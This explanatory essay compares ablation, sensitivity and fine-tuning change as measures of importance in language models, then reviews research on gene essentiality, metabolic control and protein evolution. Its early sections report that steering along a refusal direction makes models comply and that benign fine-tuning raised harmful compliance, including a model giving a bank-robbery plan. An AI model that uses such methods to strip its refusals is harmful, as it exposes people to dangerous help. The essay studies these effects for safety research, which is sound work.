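# Ablation and sensitivity as measures of importance in neural networks, and what they say about safety-relevant behaviour

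## What does it mean to call part of a network important?

A neural network is a mathematical function containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and much research tries to find out which of them matter for a given behaviour. One common method, called ablation, is to switch off a part of the network and see what stops working. Another is to change the part very slightly and measure how much the behaviour changes, which gives the part's sensitivity. People use either test to call a part "important", but the two can give different answers. This matters in AI safety, where researchers want to know which parts of a language model make it refuse dangerous requests, and which parts later training should leave unchanged.

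### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. To write an answer, the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs again.

A network computes with weights and activations. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same from one request to the next. The activations are the intermediate results for one particular text. An experimenter can overwrite an activation, which affects a single run of the model, or change a weight, which affects every run from then on.

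For each token the model carries along a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model, called the residual stream. It begins as a representation of the token itself. In the account given in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), each component of the model reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. At the end, a last matrix turns the stream into scores for the next token. The components come in layers, and each layer holds a set of attention heads followed by a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP block. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of language models, write one layer as

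$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once that layer's attention heads have added their part. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) Since every component only adds, the stream at any depth is the starting representation plus all the contributions so far. Removing an attention head therefore has a fairly clear meaning: the experimenter deletes its term from the sum. The later terms do not stay put, though, because the later components now compute theirs from a stream that lacks something.

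Attention heads move information between tokens, and MLP blocks process the information already at each token. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the Golden Gate Bridge. An attention head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one token, and an MLP block then combines them into a representation of the landmark.

A component here is any part of a network that researchers can single out and test, from a single weight to a whole layer. It can also be a direction in activation space. The residual stream at one token is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and moving that point along a fixed line changes many numbers at once, in fixed proportions. Researchers have found such a direction for refusal. Pushing the stream one way along it makes a model refuse, and pushing it the other way makes the model comply. Barez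 and colleagues warn that this direction may be only one of several structures inside a model that are involved in refusal.

### Training, fine-tuning and refusal

Training needs a measure of how badly the model is doing, and this measure is the loss. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up a little. In its simplest form, training moves every weight a small step against its slope, and repeats this many times:

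$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\nabla L$ for the gradient of the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. The gradient describes how the loss changes only near the current weights, so it may not predict the effect of setting a weight to zero.

The first and longest stage of training uses enormous amounts of text to produce a model that can continue a text plausibly. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller dataset. According to *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), the central methods became instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answer that people prefer. Direct preference optimisation later simplified training on preferences. Safety training uses the same methods to make a model decline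 harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines the intended result as a model that still follows ordinary instructions and refuses harmful ones.

Refusal is a convenient behaviour to study because researchers can count refusals, which tend to look alike. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides a refusal into a formulaic statement, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", and a rationale that explains it. Developers also rely on other safeguards. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes a strategy of combining safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release.

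Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, put 288 harmful requests to each model they tested. A second language model labelled each answer as a refusal, a deflection (a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance or incoherent text. A model's harmful compliance is the share of its answers labelled "compliance". Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined when they asked it how to rob a bank. After they fine-tuned it on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, it answered the same request with a numbered plan. After the same amount of training on school mathematics problems instead, it still declined. They tested 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, all trained on harmless data, and harmful compliance rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of them.

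So something in those 84 models changed that mattered for refusal. Whether anyone could have picked it out beforehand depends on what "mattered" means.

### Four questions in one word

A car is a simpler case than a language model. We can compare how important the ignition switch and the steering are to one behaviour, travelling down a straight, level road and staying in lane.

A part is **necessary** if the behaviour fails without it. The car doesn't move with the switch off, so the switch is necessary. The steering is less clear. If someone clamps it in the centred position, the car still drives normally on this road, but if someone removes the linkage and the front wheels turn freely, the car goes into a ditch. The experimenter has to choose which of these counts as "without the steering", and the same choice comes up in networks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes two usual ways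 of ablating a component, setting its output to zero or to its average, and notes that zero can introduce disruptions that never occur in the model's normal operation. A component can look necessary under one method but not the other.

A part is **sufficient** if it alone restores the behaviour. Turning the ignition switch is enough to start a car that is otherwise in order, but not one with an empty tank, so sufficiency depends on the state of the other parts. The usual test in a network is activation patching, in which the experimenter copies one component's activation from a run where the behaviour is present into a run where it is absent. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a network trained on protein sequences, used a much stricter test. It switched off everything except a chosen group of components and checked whether that group could still produce the behaviour. An ignition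 switch passes the patching test in a working car but fails the stricter one, because it cannot move the car without the other parts.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that necessity and sufficiency need not go together, even roughly, in an idealised network whose components simply add their contributions. Patching a component moves the output by the difference between its contributions in the two runs. Ablating it moves the output by the size of its contribution in one run, and neither quantity limits the other. As an invented example, suppose that each of two attention heads adds 3 to a "refusal score" on a harmful request and subtracts 1 on a harmless one, and that the model refuses whenever the total is above zero. The totals are 6 and −2. Copying one head's contribution from the harmful run into the harmless run gives 3 −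 1 = 2, and the model refuses, so either head is sufficient. Removing one head from the harmful run leaves 3, and the model still refuses, so neither head is necessary.

**Sensitivity** is how much the behaviour shifts when the part changes slightly. Turning the steering wheel two degrees will take the car out of its lane within seconds, while turning the ignition key two degrees does nothing. On this road, the ignition is therefore necessary but insensitive, and the steering is very sensitive but dispensable if removing it means clamping it. Philosophers of biology draw a related distinction. Weber's *Coherent Causal Control* describes causal specificity as the question of whether a cause allows fine-grained control or merely acts like a switch. This is close to sensitivity but not the same, since a cause could offer very fine control over an effect that hardly changes.

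**Change under fine-tuning.** A part is important in this sense if training that alters the part also alters the behaviour. Suppose a garage refits a car's suspension for a softer ride, and afterwards the car drifts to the left. The mechanics never touched the ignition switch, so it cannot explain the drift, even though the car needs it to run. The wheel alignment is a plausible cause, because suspension work tends to disturb it and a small disturbance is enough to make the car drift. Similarly, a part's importance under fine-tuning depends on how far training moves it, in which direction, and how that change affects the behaviour.

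The experiments of Cao and colleagues show this clearly. They fine-tuned most of their models with LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them, in this case only matrices in the attention heads. The MLP weights stayed fixed, so changes in them cannot explain why these models refused less often, even though refusal may well depend on those weights. The outcome also varied with the data, as the bank robbery example shows, and with the random seed, which alone changed harmful compliance by as much as 26 points between runs. Importance in this sense depends on both the component and the particular course of training, and it is hard to see how one could determine it from the component alone.

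People easily confuse all of these properties with decodability, which is whether a behaviour can be read off a component's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their worked example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not compute it, just as a speedometer predicts a car's speed without causing it. Changing the activations and seeing refusal change is stronger evidence, but the researchers argue that even this result holds for the conditions of the test and does not establish the mechanism of refusal.

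### Which question a safety researcher needs answered

Someone who audits a model and claims to have found the components behind its refusals needs evidence of both necessity and sufficiency. Barez and colleagues add a check for specificity, meaning that the intervention should leave other behaviours mostly unchanged, and they recommend comparing each result with random sets of components of the same size. Pruning, which means deleting components so that a model needs fewer resources to run, depends on whether those components are necessary, and the test has to cover all the deletions together. In the example of the two heads, removing either one does no harm, but removing both reduces the score to zero and the model no longer refuses.

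Editing a model means changing chosen weights to change one behaviour. The editor therefore has to know what a change of a given size will do, which is closer to what sensitivity measures. Barez and colleagues point out that finding a mechanism, even one confirmed by experiment, does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour.

A company that lets customers fine-tune its model might protect it by freezing some weights, so that the customers' training cannot alter them. To choose which weights to freeze, it needs to know how fine-tuning would change the model, but it can observe this only after training. Beforehand, it can measure the effect of removing parts of the model and how sensitive the model is to changes in them, and hope that one of these measures predicts the effect of fine-tuning.

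Molecular biologists have faced a similar choice. They often knock out a gene to find out what it does, and ablation in neural networks is also called "knockout". A knockout tests whether the gene is necessary. Mannakee and Gutenkunst (2016), in *Selection on Network Dynamics Drives Differential Rates of Protein Domain Evolution*, argued that this is the wrong test for predicting how fast a protein evolves, because most mutations that change a protein leave it working, only somewhat better or worse. They instead estimated how small changes in a protein's activity would affect the biochemical network around it. Fine-tuning usually resembles these mutations, since it changes many weights slightly and seldom disables a component.

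Applied to neural networks, their argument implies that a component's sensitivity is a better predictor than its removal effect of whether refusal and other safety-relevant behaviour will change when fine-tuning alters that component. This claim is false if removal effects predict those changes just as well, or if neither measure predicts them better than how much training changed each component.

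## Do essential genes evolve more slowly than dispensable ones?

Essential genes do tend to evolve more slowly than dispensable ones, but the relationship is surprisingly weak. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually encodes one protein, and biologists had long assumed a link, reasoning that changes to the genes an organism cannot live without would harm it most. In *On Some Principles Governing Molecular Evolution*, Kimura and Ohta (1974) listed as one of five general principles that functionally less important molecules evolve faster than more important ones. Biologists still rely on this principle when they infer that a stretch of DNA must do something important because it hardly differs between distant species. They could not test it systematically until about 2000, when they had both knockout results and sequences for hundreds of genes.

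### Measuring importance and rate

Researchers call a gene essential if knocking it out (deleting or disabling it) kills the organism or makes it infertile. In yeast, a single-celled fungus, they can measure a gene's importance more finely by comparing the growth of a strain that lacks the gene with that of normal yeast.

Biologists measure how fast a gene evolves by comparing its sequence in two related species. Mutations arise in single individuals and most die out, but a few spread until the whole species carries them. Such a mutation is said to be fixed, and the change is called a substitution. Some substitutions alter the protein. Others are silent, because several short DNA sequences can code for the same amino acid, the building block of proteins. dN is the number of protein-altering substitutions divided by the number of places in the gene where one could occur, and dS is the same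 figure for silent substitutions.

If silent changes make no difference to the organism, dS depends only on the mutation rate, and dN/dS measures how fast the protein evolves relative to that rate. A ratio of 0.1 means that protein-altering mutations became fixed a tenth as often as silent ones, presumably because most of them did harm and their carriers left fewer offspring, a process called purifying selection. *Position Matters* (Alvarez-Ponce, Feyertag and Chakraborty, 2017) explains that a ratio of one is expected if changes to the protein made no difference, and that a ratio above one suggests natural selection favoured them.

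### Why a severe knockout need not mean slow evolution

Wilson and colleagues separated two meanings of "important" in 1977. One is the probability P that a random mutation is compatible with the gene's function. The other is the probability Q that the organism can survive and reproduce normally without the gene. A knockout tests only Q. Whether a protein is vital or dispensable, it could still work after most changes to its sequence or stop working after almost any.

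In *Why Is the Correlation between Gene Importance and Gene Evolutionary Rate So Weak?*, Wang and Zhang (2009) turned this split into a formula. They assumed, unrealistically, that every mutation either destroys a gene's function or has no effect on it. The share of mutations that destroy the function is α = 1 − P, and the harm from losing the gene is β = 1 − Q. If N individuals each carry two copies of the gene, and each copy mutates at a rate u per generation, 2Nu new mutations appear in the population every generation.

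Of these, 2Nu(1 − α) are harmless. Only luck decides whether a harmless mutation spreads, so each has the same chance of taking over as any other copy in the population, which is 1/(2N). Multiplying the two gives u(1 − α) harmless substitutions per generation, whatever the population size. The other 2Nuα mutations destroy the gene, and each becomes fixed with some probability f. The total substitution rate k is therefore

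$$k = u(1-\alpha) + 2Nu\alpha f$$

The harm β enters only through f. For an idealised population that mates at random and keeps a constant size, Kimura's standard result gives

$$f = \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{e^{2N\beta}-1}$$

when a mutation costs β to an individual with two damaged copies and half as much to an individual with one. The denominator grows extremely fast as β rises. As an example, take a population of one million and a gene in which 60% of mutations are destructive. If losing the gene costs nothing, k equals u. If it costs one millionth of the organism's fitness (roughly, its expected number of offspring), k falls to 0.59u. At one hundred-thousandth, k is 0.40u, and it stays there whether the loss costs 10% of fitness or kills the organism. Once β is well above 1/N, the rate depends on how many mutations break the gene and hardly at all on how much the organism suffers when it breaks.

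But many real mutations only impair a protein slightly, and this could restore the expected relationship. Suppose a mutation removes one hundred-thousandth of a gene's function and causes a proportional share of the harm. In the same population, it would almost never become fixed in an essential gene. In a gene whose complete loss reduces fitness by only 10%, it would become fixed about a third as often as a harmless mutation. Wang and Zhang simulated 1,000 genes with many slightly and moderately harmful mutations and found a correlation of −0.83 between importance and rate, where −1 would mean that more important genes always evolve more slowly and 0 would mean no relationship. Nobody knew how common such mutations are in nature, so nobody could work out from theory alone how strong the real correlation should be.

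### The dispute over rodents, yeast and bacteria

Smith's doctoral thesis, *Searching for Sense in the Library of Babel* (1999), includes an early test that he published with his supervisor, Laurence Hurst. They compared the mouse and rat versions of 175 genes with known knockout results in mice. As predicted, the 67 essential genes had a lower average dN/dS (0.153) than the 108 non-essential ones (0.275). However, 34 of the non-essential genes were immune genes, compared with only three of the essential ones, and immune genes tend to evolve quickly, probably because parasites keep evolving too. Without the immune genes, the averages were 0.155 and 0.198, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

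Smith and Hurst suggested that natural selection may be too effective for the severity of a knockout to matter. In a reasonably large population, a mutation that reduces fitness by 10% is no more likely to become fixed than one that reduces it by 20%. Both fall on the flat part of the curve given by the formula above. However, with only 138 genes left, their test could have missed a modest difference.

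In 2001 Hirsh and Fraser used growth measurements for yeast deletion strains and estimated evolutionary rates by comparing yeast proteins with those of a nematode worm. Proteins whose loss slowed growth more had evolved more slowly, but essential genes as a group had not evolved at a different rate from non-essential ones. They argued that many non-essential genes contribute enough to fitness that natural selection conserves them as strongly as essential ones.

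Both studies were small, with 175 and 287 genes, and used species that had diverged at least tens of millions of years ago. Jordan, Rogozin and colleagues (2002), in *Essential Genes Are More Evolutionarily Conserved Than Are Nonessential Genes in Bacteria*, compared two strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The average dN/dS was 0.045 for 205 essential genes and 0.084 for 1,794 non-essential ones. They found similar differences in two other bacteria, where they assumed that a gene was essential if its counterpart in *E. coli* was. To check whether one type of gene explained the difference, as immune genes had in rodents, they divided the *E. coli* genes into four broad functional groups. Essential genes changed significantly more slowly in three of the groups, and the fourth contained only 12 essential genes.

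Pál, Papp and Hurst (2003), in *Rate of evolution and gene dispensability*, repeated the yeast analysis with larger data sets and found no evidence that dispensability explained evolutionary rates. Hirsh and Fraser (2003), in a reply with the same title, answered that Jordan and colleagues had since confirmed the relationship in bacteria. They wrote that it also appeared in the new yeast data, but that Pál and colleagues had missed it because of their methods.

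A genome sometimes contains two versions of a gene. If an experimenter deletes one, the other may take over its work, as either of the two attention heads in the earlier example could do for the other. The deleted gene then looks dispensable, even if most changes to its sequence would be harmful. Using a nearly complete set of yeast deletions, Yang, Gu and Li found in 2003 that the correlation between dispensability and evolutionary rate was weak and disappeared when they excluded duplicates. Duplicates were more dispensable than single-copy genes on average but evolved more slowly, the opposite of what the principle predicts. Alvarez-Ponce and colleagues found that duplicates also evolved more slowly among human genes, with a median dN/dS of 0.085, compared with 0.127 for single-copy genes.

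Duplicate genes do not always work as backups either. *Investigating Different Duplication Pattern of Essential Genes in Mouse and Human* reports that 41% of duplicated mouse genes are essential, slightly less than the 47% of single-copy genes, and that in humans duplicated genes are essential more often than single-copy ones.

Later work mostly supports a weak but real correlation. Two 2005 reanalyses of yeast data, which Wang and Zhang cite, found that the correlation remained significant after controls for other factors. In one of them, non-essential proteins evolved 1.4 times as fast as essential ones in comparisons with closely related species, but only 1.1 times as fast in comparisons with distant ones, perhaps because a gene's importance changes over long periods. Alvarez-Ponce and colleagues classified about 13,000 human genes as essential or non-essential by whether knocking out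 the mouse version was lethal. The median dN/dS was 0.067 for essential genes and 0.106 for the rest. The correlation between essentiality and dN/dS was −0.18, which is too weak to predict much about how fast any particular gene evolves.

### Does the laboratory measure the wrong kind of importance?

One popular explanation for the weak correlation was that laboratory conditions are too favourable. About 80% of yeast genes are not essential in a nutrient-rich medium, but most of these genes affect growth under some other conditions. If a gene's importance in the wild differs from its importance in the laboratory, laboratory experiments could miss a strong correlation between importance in the wild and rate of evolution.

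Wang and Zhang tested this with 3,999 yeast genes. They ranked the genes by how much deletion slowed growth and by dN, which they measured against a closely related yeast species. In rich medium, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.22. The strongest correlation in 418 other conditions was −0.24. About three-quarters of those conditions were drug treatments, and the rest were stresses such as unusual temperatures or acidity. Squaring these correlations gives a rough estimate of the variation they account for, which is only 5 or 6%.

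But wild yeast does not live on laboratory drugs, so they also simulated 10,000 diets with randomly chosen nutrients. The simulation covered 632 chemical reactions and the 546 genes that encode their enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions. To "delete" a gene, they set the flow through its reaction to zero and calculated the fastest growth that the remaining reactions allowed. The strongest correlation for any diet was −0.22, compared with −0.16 for growth measured in rich medium after deleting the same genes. A further 100,000 diets gave almost the same range of results. Since yeast may have evolved in several environments, they also searched for the weighted average of conditions that gave the strongest correlation, but this improved the result only slightly.

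The explanation failed even though picking the best result from so many conditions favoured it. This is probably because enzyme genes that were essential on every simulated diet did not evolve significantly more slowly than the others. These genes are at least as important as any other in all conditions, so while they evolve at ordinary speeds, no choice of diet could produce a strong correlation between importance and evolutionary rate.

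Imprecise measurements could not explain the weak relationship between importance and evolutionary rate either. Wang and Zhang estimated that growth measurements in the 418 conditions, though noisy, could still have explained up to 52% of the variation in rates, but the best of them explained 4.3%. Important genes might also contain fewer sites where a mutation does damage, which would offset the effect of their importance. As a rough measure of how common such sites are (α), Wang and Zhang used the share of each protein that lies in its functional domains (regions with a recognisable structure or role). After they controlled for evolutionary rate, this share had no relationship with importance.

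They also counted how often 12 species of fungi had lost each gene. The effect of knocking out a gene correlated even more weakly with these losses than with dN, even though a lost gene is the closest thing in nature to a knockout. This may be partly because each gene had been lost only a few times, which makes the counts unreliable.

Essential genes can also change a lot and remain essential. *Multiple intermolecular interactions facilitate rapid evolution of essential genes* reports replacing 84 essential yeast genes with their counterparts from four other yeast species. For 44 of the genes, all four replacements worked, even after almost half a billion years of separate evolution. For the other 40, at least one counterpart had become incompatible.

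Biologists still find the principle useful because those who search for functional DNA usually look at extremely conserved sequences, where it works fairly well. It is much less useful for ranking ordinary genes. If we pick two yeast genes at random, the one that evolves more slowly is the more important one only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. But Wang and Zhang found that this rises to 81% when more than 95% of all genes lie between the two in the ranking by evolutionary rate. Of the 5% of genes that had changed least, 55% were essential in rich medium, compared with 20% of the rest.

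### Expression level as a better predictor

In yeast, a protein's rate of evolution depends much more on its gene's expression level (how much messenger RNA or protein the cell makes from it) than on whether the gene is essential. Abundant proteins evolve slowly. Alvarez-Ponce and colleagues describe an analysis in which a combination of expression measures accounted for 43% of the variation in yeast rates, while the other combinations of factors accounted for less than 1%. They also report the objection that biologists can measure expression more accurately than many other properties of genes. In a later analysis that made the measurements equally noisy, they note, the factors had comparable effects.

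Expression's lead over essentiality is much less clear in humans. In Alvarez-Ponce and colleagues' own data, expression measures correlated with dN/dS at between −0.16 and −0.19, no more strongly than essentiality did. The number of proteins that a protein interacts with correlated more strongly, at −0.26. But the researchers averaged messenger RNA over 32 tissues, and the choice of tissue matters. Usmanova, Plata and Vitkup (2024), in *Functional Optimization in Distinct Tissues and Conditions Constrains the Rate of Protein Evolution*, found that expression in the nervous system best predicts how fast animal proteins evolve, and that adding all other tissues explains less than 4% more of the variation. This fits Smith's rodent data, in which neuron-specific genes had less than half the dN/dS of other non-immune genes.

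Researchers disagree about why abundant proteins evolve slowly. *What Has Genomics Taught An Evolutionary Biologist?* describes one account, in which proteins sometimes fold into the wrong shape and can then poison the cell. A mutation that makes misfolding slightly more likely does more damage if the cell makes a million copies of the protein than if it makes a hundred. Other accounts, listed in *Purifying selection enduringly acts on the sequence evolution of highly expressed proteins*, involve errors and delays in building proteins, or proteins that stick to the wrong partners. Usmanova and colleagues doubt the misfolding account because properties such as a protein's stability and stickiness usually explain only 1 to 5% of the variation in evolutionary rates.

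They propose instead that natural selection makes abundant proteins more efficient because this spares the cell from making extra copies. If an enzyme becomes 1% less efficient, the cell needs about 1% more of it to do the same work. That is one extra copy of an enzyme present in 100 copies, but 10,000 extra copies of one present in a million. Highly efficient enzymes should evolve slowly, since more of their possible mutations would make them worse.

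To test this, Usmanova and colleagues compared each enzyme's maximum speed with that of the fastest known enzyme for the same type of reaction. Enzymes closer to the fastest known speed tended to have evolved more slowly. The correlation with dN was −0.55 in humans (70 enzymes), −0.63 in thale cress, a small plant (42 enzymes), and −0.50 in *E. coli* (24 enzymes). These correlations are much stronger than those with knockout severity, but the samples are small, and researchers can't measure most proteins this way.

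On this account, a protein evolves slowly when a slight loss of efficiency, multiplied by the number of copies the cell makes, does a lot of harm. A knockout does not measure that harm, because it removes the protein's function and also frees the resources the cell used to make it. Mannakee and Gutenkunst came closer by directly estimating the effect of small changes, using a quantity they called dynamical influence.

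## Do small changes in a protein's activity predict its evolution better?

Dynamical influence is related to an older quantity, the control coefficient, which biochemists devised in the early 1970s. They wanted to know what limits the flux through a metabolic pathway, meaning the rate at which a chain of enzymes turns a starting material into a product. The usual answer was that every pathway has one "rate-limiting step". According to *In Remembrance*, Höfer's (2007) obituary of the biophysicist Reinhart Heinrich, Heinrich and Tom Rapoport in Berlin replaced this vague idea with a precise definition. Henrik Kacser and Jim Burns developed the same theory, now called metabolic control theory, in Edinburgh at about the same time.

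### Control in a chain of enzymes

An enzyme's flux control coefficient is the percentage change in flux for each percentage change in that enzyme's activity, when the change is very small:

$$C_i = \frac{dJ/J}{de_i/e_i}$$

Here $J$ is the flux and $e_i$ is the activity of enzyme $i$. A coefficient of 1 means that losing 1% of the enzyme's activity reduces the flux by 1%, and a coefficient of 0 means that a small loss does not change the flux.

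As an invented example, take a chain of three enzymes with activities of 1, 10 and 100. In the simplest model of such a chain,

$$J \propto \frac{1}{1/e_1 + 1/e_2 + 1/e_3}$$

Each term $1/e_i$ acts like a resistance. The three resistances are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, which add up to 1.11. Differentiating the formula shows that each enzyme's control coefficient is its resistance divided by this total.

| Enzyme | Activity | Control coefficient | Flux lost if activity halves | Flux lost if the enzyme is absent |
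|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.90 | 47% | 100% |
| Second | 10 | 0.09 | 8% | 100% |
| Third | 100 | 0.01 | 1% | 100% |

A knockout experiment would rank the three enzymes equally, since the flux stops without any one of them. Their control coefficients differ a hundredfold.

The third enzyme does matter when most of its activity is lost. A 99% fall, from 100 to 1, reduces the chain's flux by 47% and raises the enzyme's control coefficient from 0.01 to 0.48. *Tobacco ‘antisense’ lines with a stepwise reduction in Rubisco* (2026) describes this as the typical pattern in real pathways, where the flux falls more and more steeply as experimenters remove more of an enzyme. Some coefficients are negative because, where a pathway branches, a slight loss of an enzyme in one branch can increase the flux through the other.

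Meanwhile, the first enzyme's coefficient has dropped from 0.90 to 0.48, although the enzyme itself has not changed. *The genetic landscape of a metabolic interaction* (2024) stresses that, under the theory, an enzyme's control coefficient depends on how fast all the other enzymes in the pathway work. The same mutation can therefore have a large effect in one cell and almost none in another.

Phenylketonuria is a human example. People inherit this serious disease when both their copies of the gene for a particular enzyme are defective, which leaves them without the enzyme. Carriers have one working copy and about half the normal amount of enzyme, yet they have no symptoms, as Cornish-Bowden (2017) points out in *Abstracts from the 3rd Conference on Aneuploidy and Cancer*.

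### How dynamical influence works

Mannakee and Gutenkunst thought that typical mutations resemble the small changes in the table more than the knockouts, so ideally they would have made many random mutations in many proteins and measured the effect of each. Because that was still too difficult, they used other biologists' computer models of particular biochemical networks.

Each model is a set of differential equations that track the concentrations of proteins and other molecules over time. Their rate constants represent how fast a protein does a particular job, such as binding to a partner or attaching a phosphate group to another protein. A small change in one or more of a protein's rate constants represents a mutation that slightly impairs it.

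Control coefficients usually describe a steady flow, but a signalling network responds to a stimulus and then settles down again, and the timing of the response may matter as much as its final level. Mannakee and Gutenkunst therefore measured the effect on the whole response. They defined the dynamical influence $\kappa_i$ of a rate constant $k_i$ by

$$\kappa_i^2 = \sum_{c}\sum_{y}\frac{1}{T_c}\int_0^{T_c}\left(\frac{dy_c(t)}{dk_i}\,\frac{k_i}{y_{\max}}\right)^2 dt$$

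where $y_c(t)$ is the concentration of molecule $y$ at time $t$ under stimulus $c$, $T_c$ is the length of the simulation, and $y_{\max}$ is the highest concentration that the molecule reaches under any stimulus.

The bracket is the sensitivity of one molecule at one moment. If raising the rate constant by 1% raises the concentration by 0.5% of its maximum, the bracket equals 0.5. Squaring it stops increases and decreases from cancelling out. The integral averages over time, and the two sums add up all molecules and all stimuli. The bracket divides by the maximum concentration because many signalling molecules start at a concentration of zero, where an ordinary control coefficient, which divides by the current concentration, is undefined.

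The last step is to move from rate constants to proteins. A protein often has several domains that do different jobs, and one domain may take part in several reactions. Mannakee and Gutenkunst scored each domain by the geometric mean of its rate constants' influences, so a domain with influences of 1 and 0.01 scores 0.1. An ordinary average would give 0.505, which mostly reflects the larger number. A real mutation probably affects some of a domain's rate constants more than others, but they had too little data to account for this.

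### Results from 18 networks

They analysed 12 vertebrate networks and 6 yeast networks that carry signals inside cells or make molecules. Every model had some experimental support and covered at least eight proteins. They also calculated dN/dS for each domain.

Mannakee and Gutenkunst compared domains only within the same network, because the models don't account for how much each network matters to the organism. A large disturbance of one network may matter less than a slight disturbance of another. More influential domains had evolved more slowly in 10 of the 12 vertebrate cases and all 6 yeast cases. They then combined the 18 correlations in a random-effects meta-analysis, which gives more weight to networks with more domains and allows the true correlation to differ between networks.

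| Measure | Mean correlation with dN/dS | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamical influence | −0.23 | −0.35 to −0.11 |
| Number of tissues expressing the gene (vertebrates) | −0.25 | −0.34 to −0.15 |
| Number of interaction partners | −0.21 | −0.31 to −0.11 |
| Centrality in the interaction network | −0.18 | −0.26 to −0.10 |
| Expression level | −0.14 | −0.29 to 0.00 |
| Knockout: essential or not | −0.12 | −0.28 to 0.04 |
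| Knockout: growth rate (yeast) | −0.02 | −0.15 to 0.11 |
| Dynamical influence, controlling for all the others | −0.13 | −0.25 to 0.00 |

So domains where small changes matter more evolve more slowly. But Mannakee and Gutenkunst compared domains with one another and never compared a small change with a knockout of the same protein, so their result doesn't show which matters more.

They also found no significant correlation between the two kinds of importance. Dynamical influence correlated at 0.08 with essentiality and at 0.11 with the growth rate of yeast after a knockout. In these networks, then, knowing how severe a protein's knockout is would have been little help in predicting how sensitive the network is to small changes in that protein. However, both intervals are wide enough to allow a true correlation of about 0.3.

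The correlation of −0.23 is modest. It accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in evolutionary rate, no more than knockout severity did in Wang and Zhang's yeast data. We can't use these figures to rank the two measures, because one study compared genes across a whole genome and the other compared domains within small networks. Even within the 18 networks, the intervals for dynamical influence and essentiality overlap a lot. Mannakee and Gutenkunst reported that one correlation was significant and the other was not, which doesn't show that one is larger than the other.

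The comparison was also slightly unfair to knockouts. A knockout removes a whole protein, so all its domains get the same score, which cannot explain why one domain evolved faster than its neighbour. Dynamical influence can differ between domains of the same protein.

Once they controlled for expression, network position and knockout effects, the correlation fell to −0.13 and its interval just reached zero. They also shuffled the data 10,000 times to see how often chance produced a correlation as strong, which gave a p-value of 0.0125. These results suggest that dynamical influence probably adds a little to the older predictors.

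The two networks with the opposite sign were the one that detects light in the eye and the one that responds to interleukin-6, an immune signal. Another research group had already identified both as adapting in humans. Mannakee and Gutenkunst argued that where natural selection favours change, it may act most on the proteins that can change the network most, which would then evolve quickly. This explanation is plausible, and the evidence of adaptation came from separate data. But the explanation makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a negative correlation then counts as selection against harmful changes and a positive one as adaptation.

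### Uncertain models and sloppy parameters

A domain's dynamical influence depends on which model a biologist built. When two models contained the same domains, their influence scores had an average correlation of only 0.26. Measurements of yeast gene expression from different laboratories agree much more closely (about 0.62), while datasets that count a protein's interaction partners agree less (0.11). Noise of this kind usually weakens a correlation, so the true relationship between influence and evolutionary rate could be stronger than the measured correlation of −0.23.

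The rate constants are another source of doubt. Biologists can rarely measure them directly, so they adjust them until the model reproduces experimental results. Very different values may fit equally well, because models in systems biology tend to be "sloppy", meaning that their behaviour depends strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on most others. Researchers can describe this pattern with Fisher information.

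In the chain of three enzymes, for example, the flux would stay within 1% of its original value if the third enzyme's activity were anywhere between 50 and 1,000. Flux measurements could therefore be used to estimate the first enzyme's activity quite well but leave the third's almost unknown. Yet across that range the first enzyme has the largest control coefficient and the third has the smallest, so even a very wrong estimate of the third enzyme's activity could lead to the correct conclusion that it has little effect on the flux.

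Mannakee and Gutenkunst checked whether this holds in a real model of how cells respond to the growth factors EGF and NGF. Earlier researchers had collected 2,000 sets of rate constants for it, all consistent with the data from 14 experiments. Many individual constants varied more than ten-thousandfold between sets, but the domains' influence scores varied far less. The median correlation between the domain rankings from two randomly chosen sets was 0.74. The correlation between influence and evolutionary rate varied in strength but was negative for 99.8% of the sets. Mannakee and Gutenkunst expected the other 17 models to behave similarly but could not test this without the original data.

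The formula uses derivatives, which describe infinitely small changes, whereas mutations have effects of a definite size. Replacing the derivatives with changes of 25% in either direction gave almost exactly the same ranking of domains. In the chain of enzymes, even halving the activities also leaves the enzymes' order of importance unchanged. They become equally important only as the loss of activity approaches 100%.

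### Other studies of sensitivity and evolution

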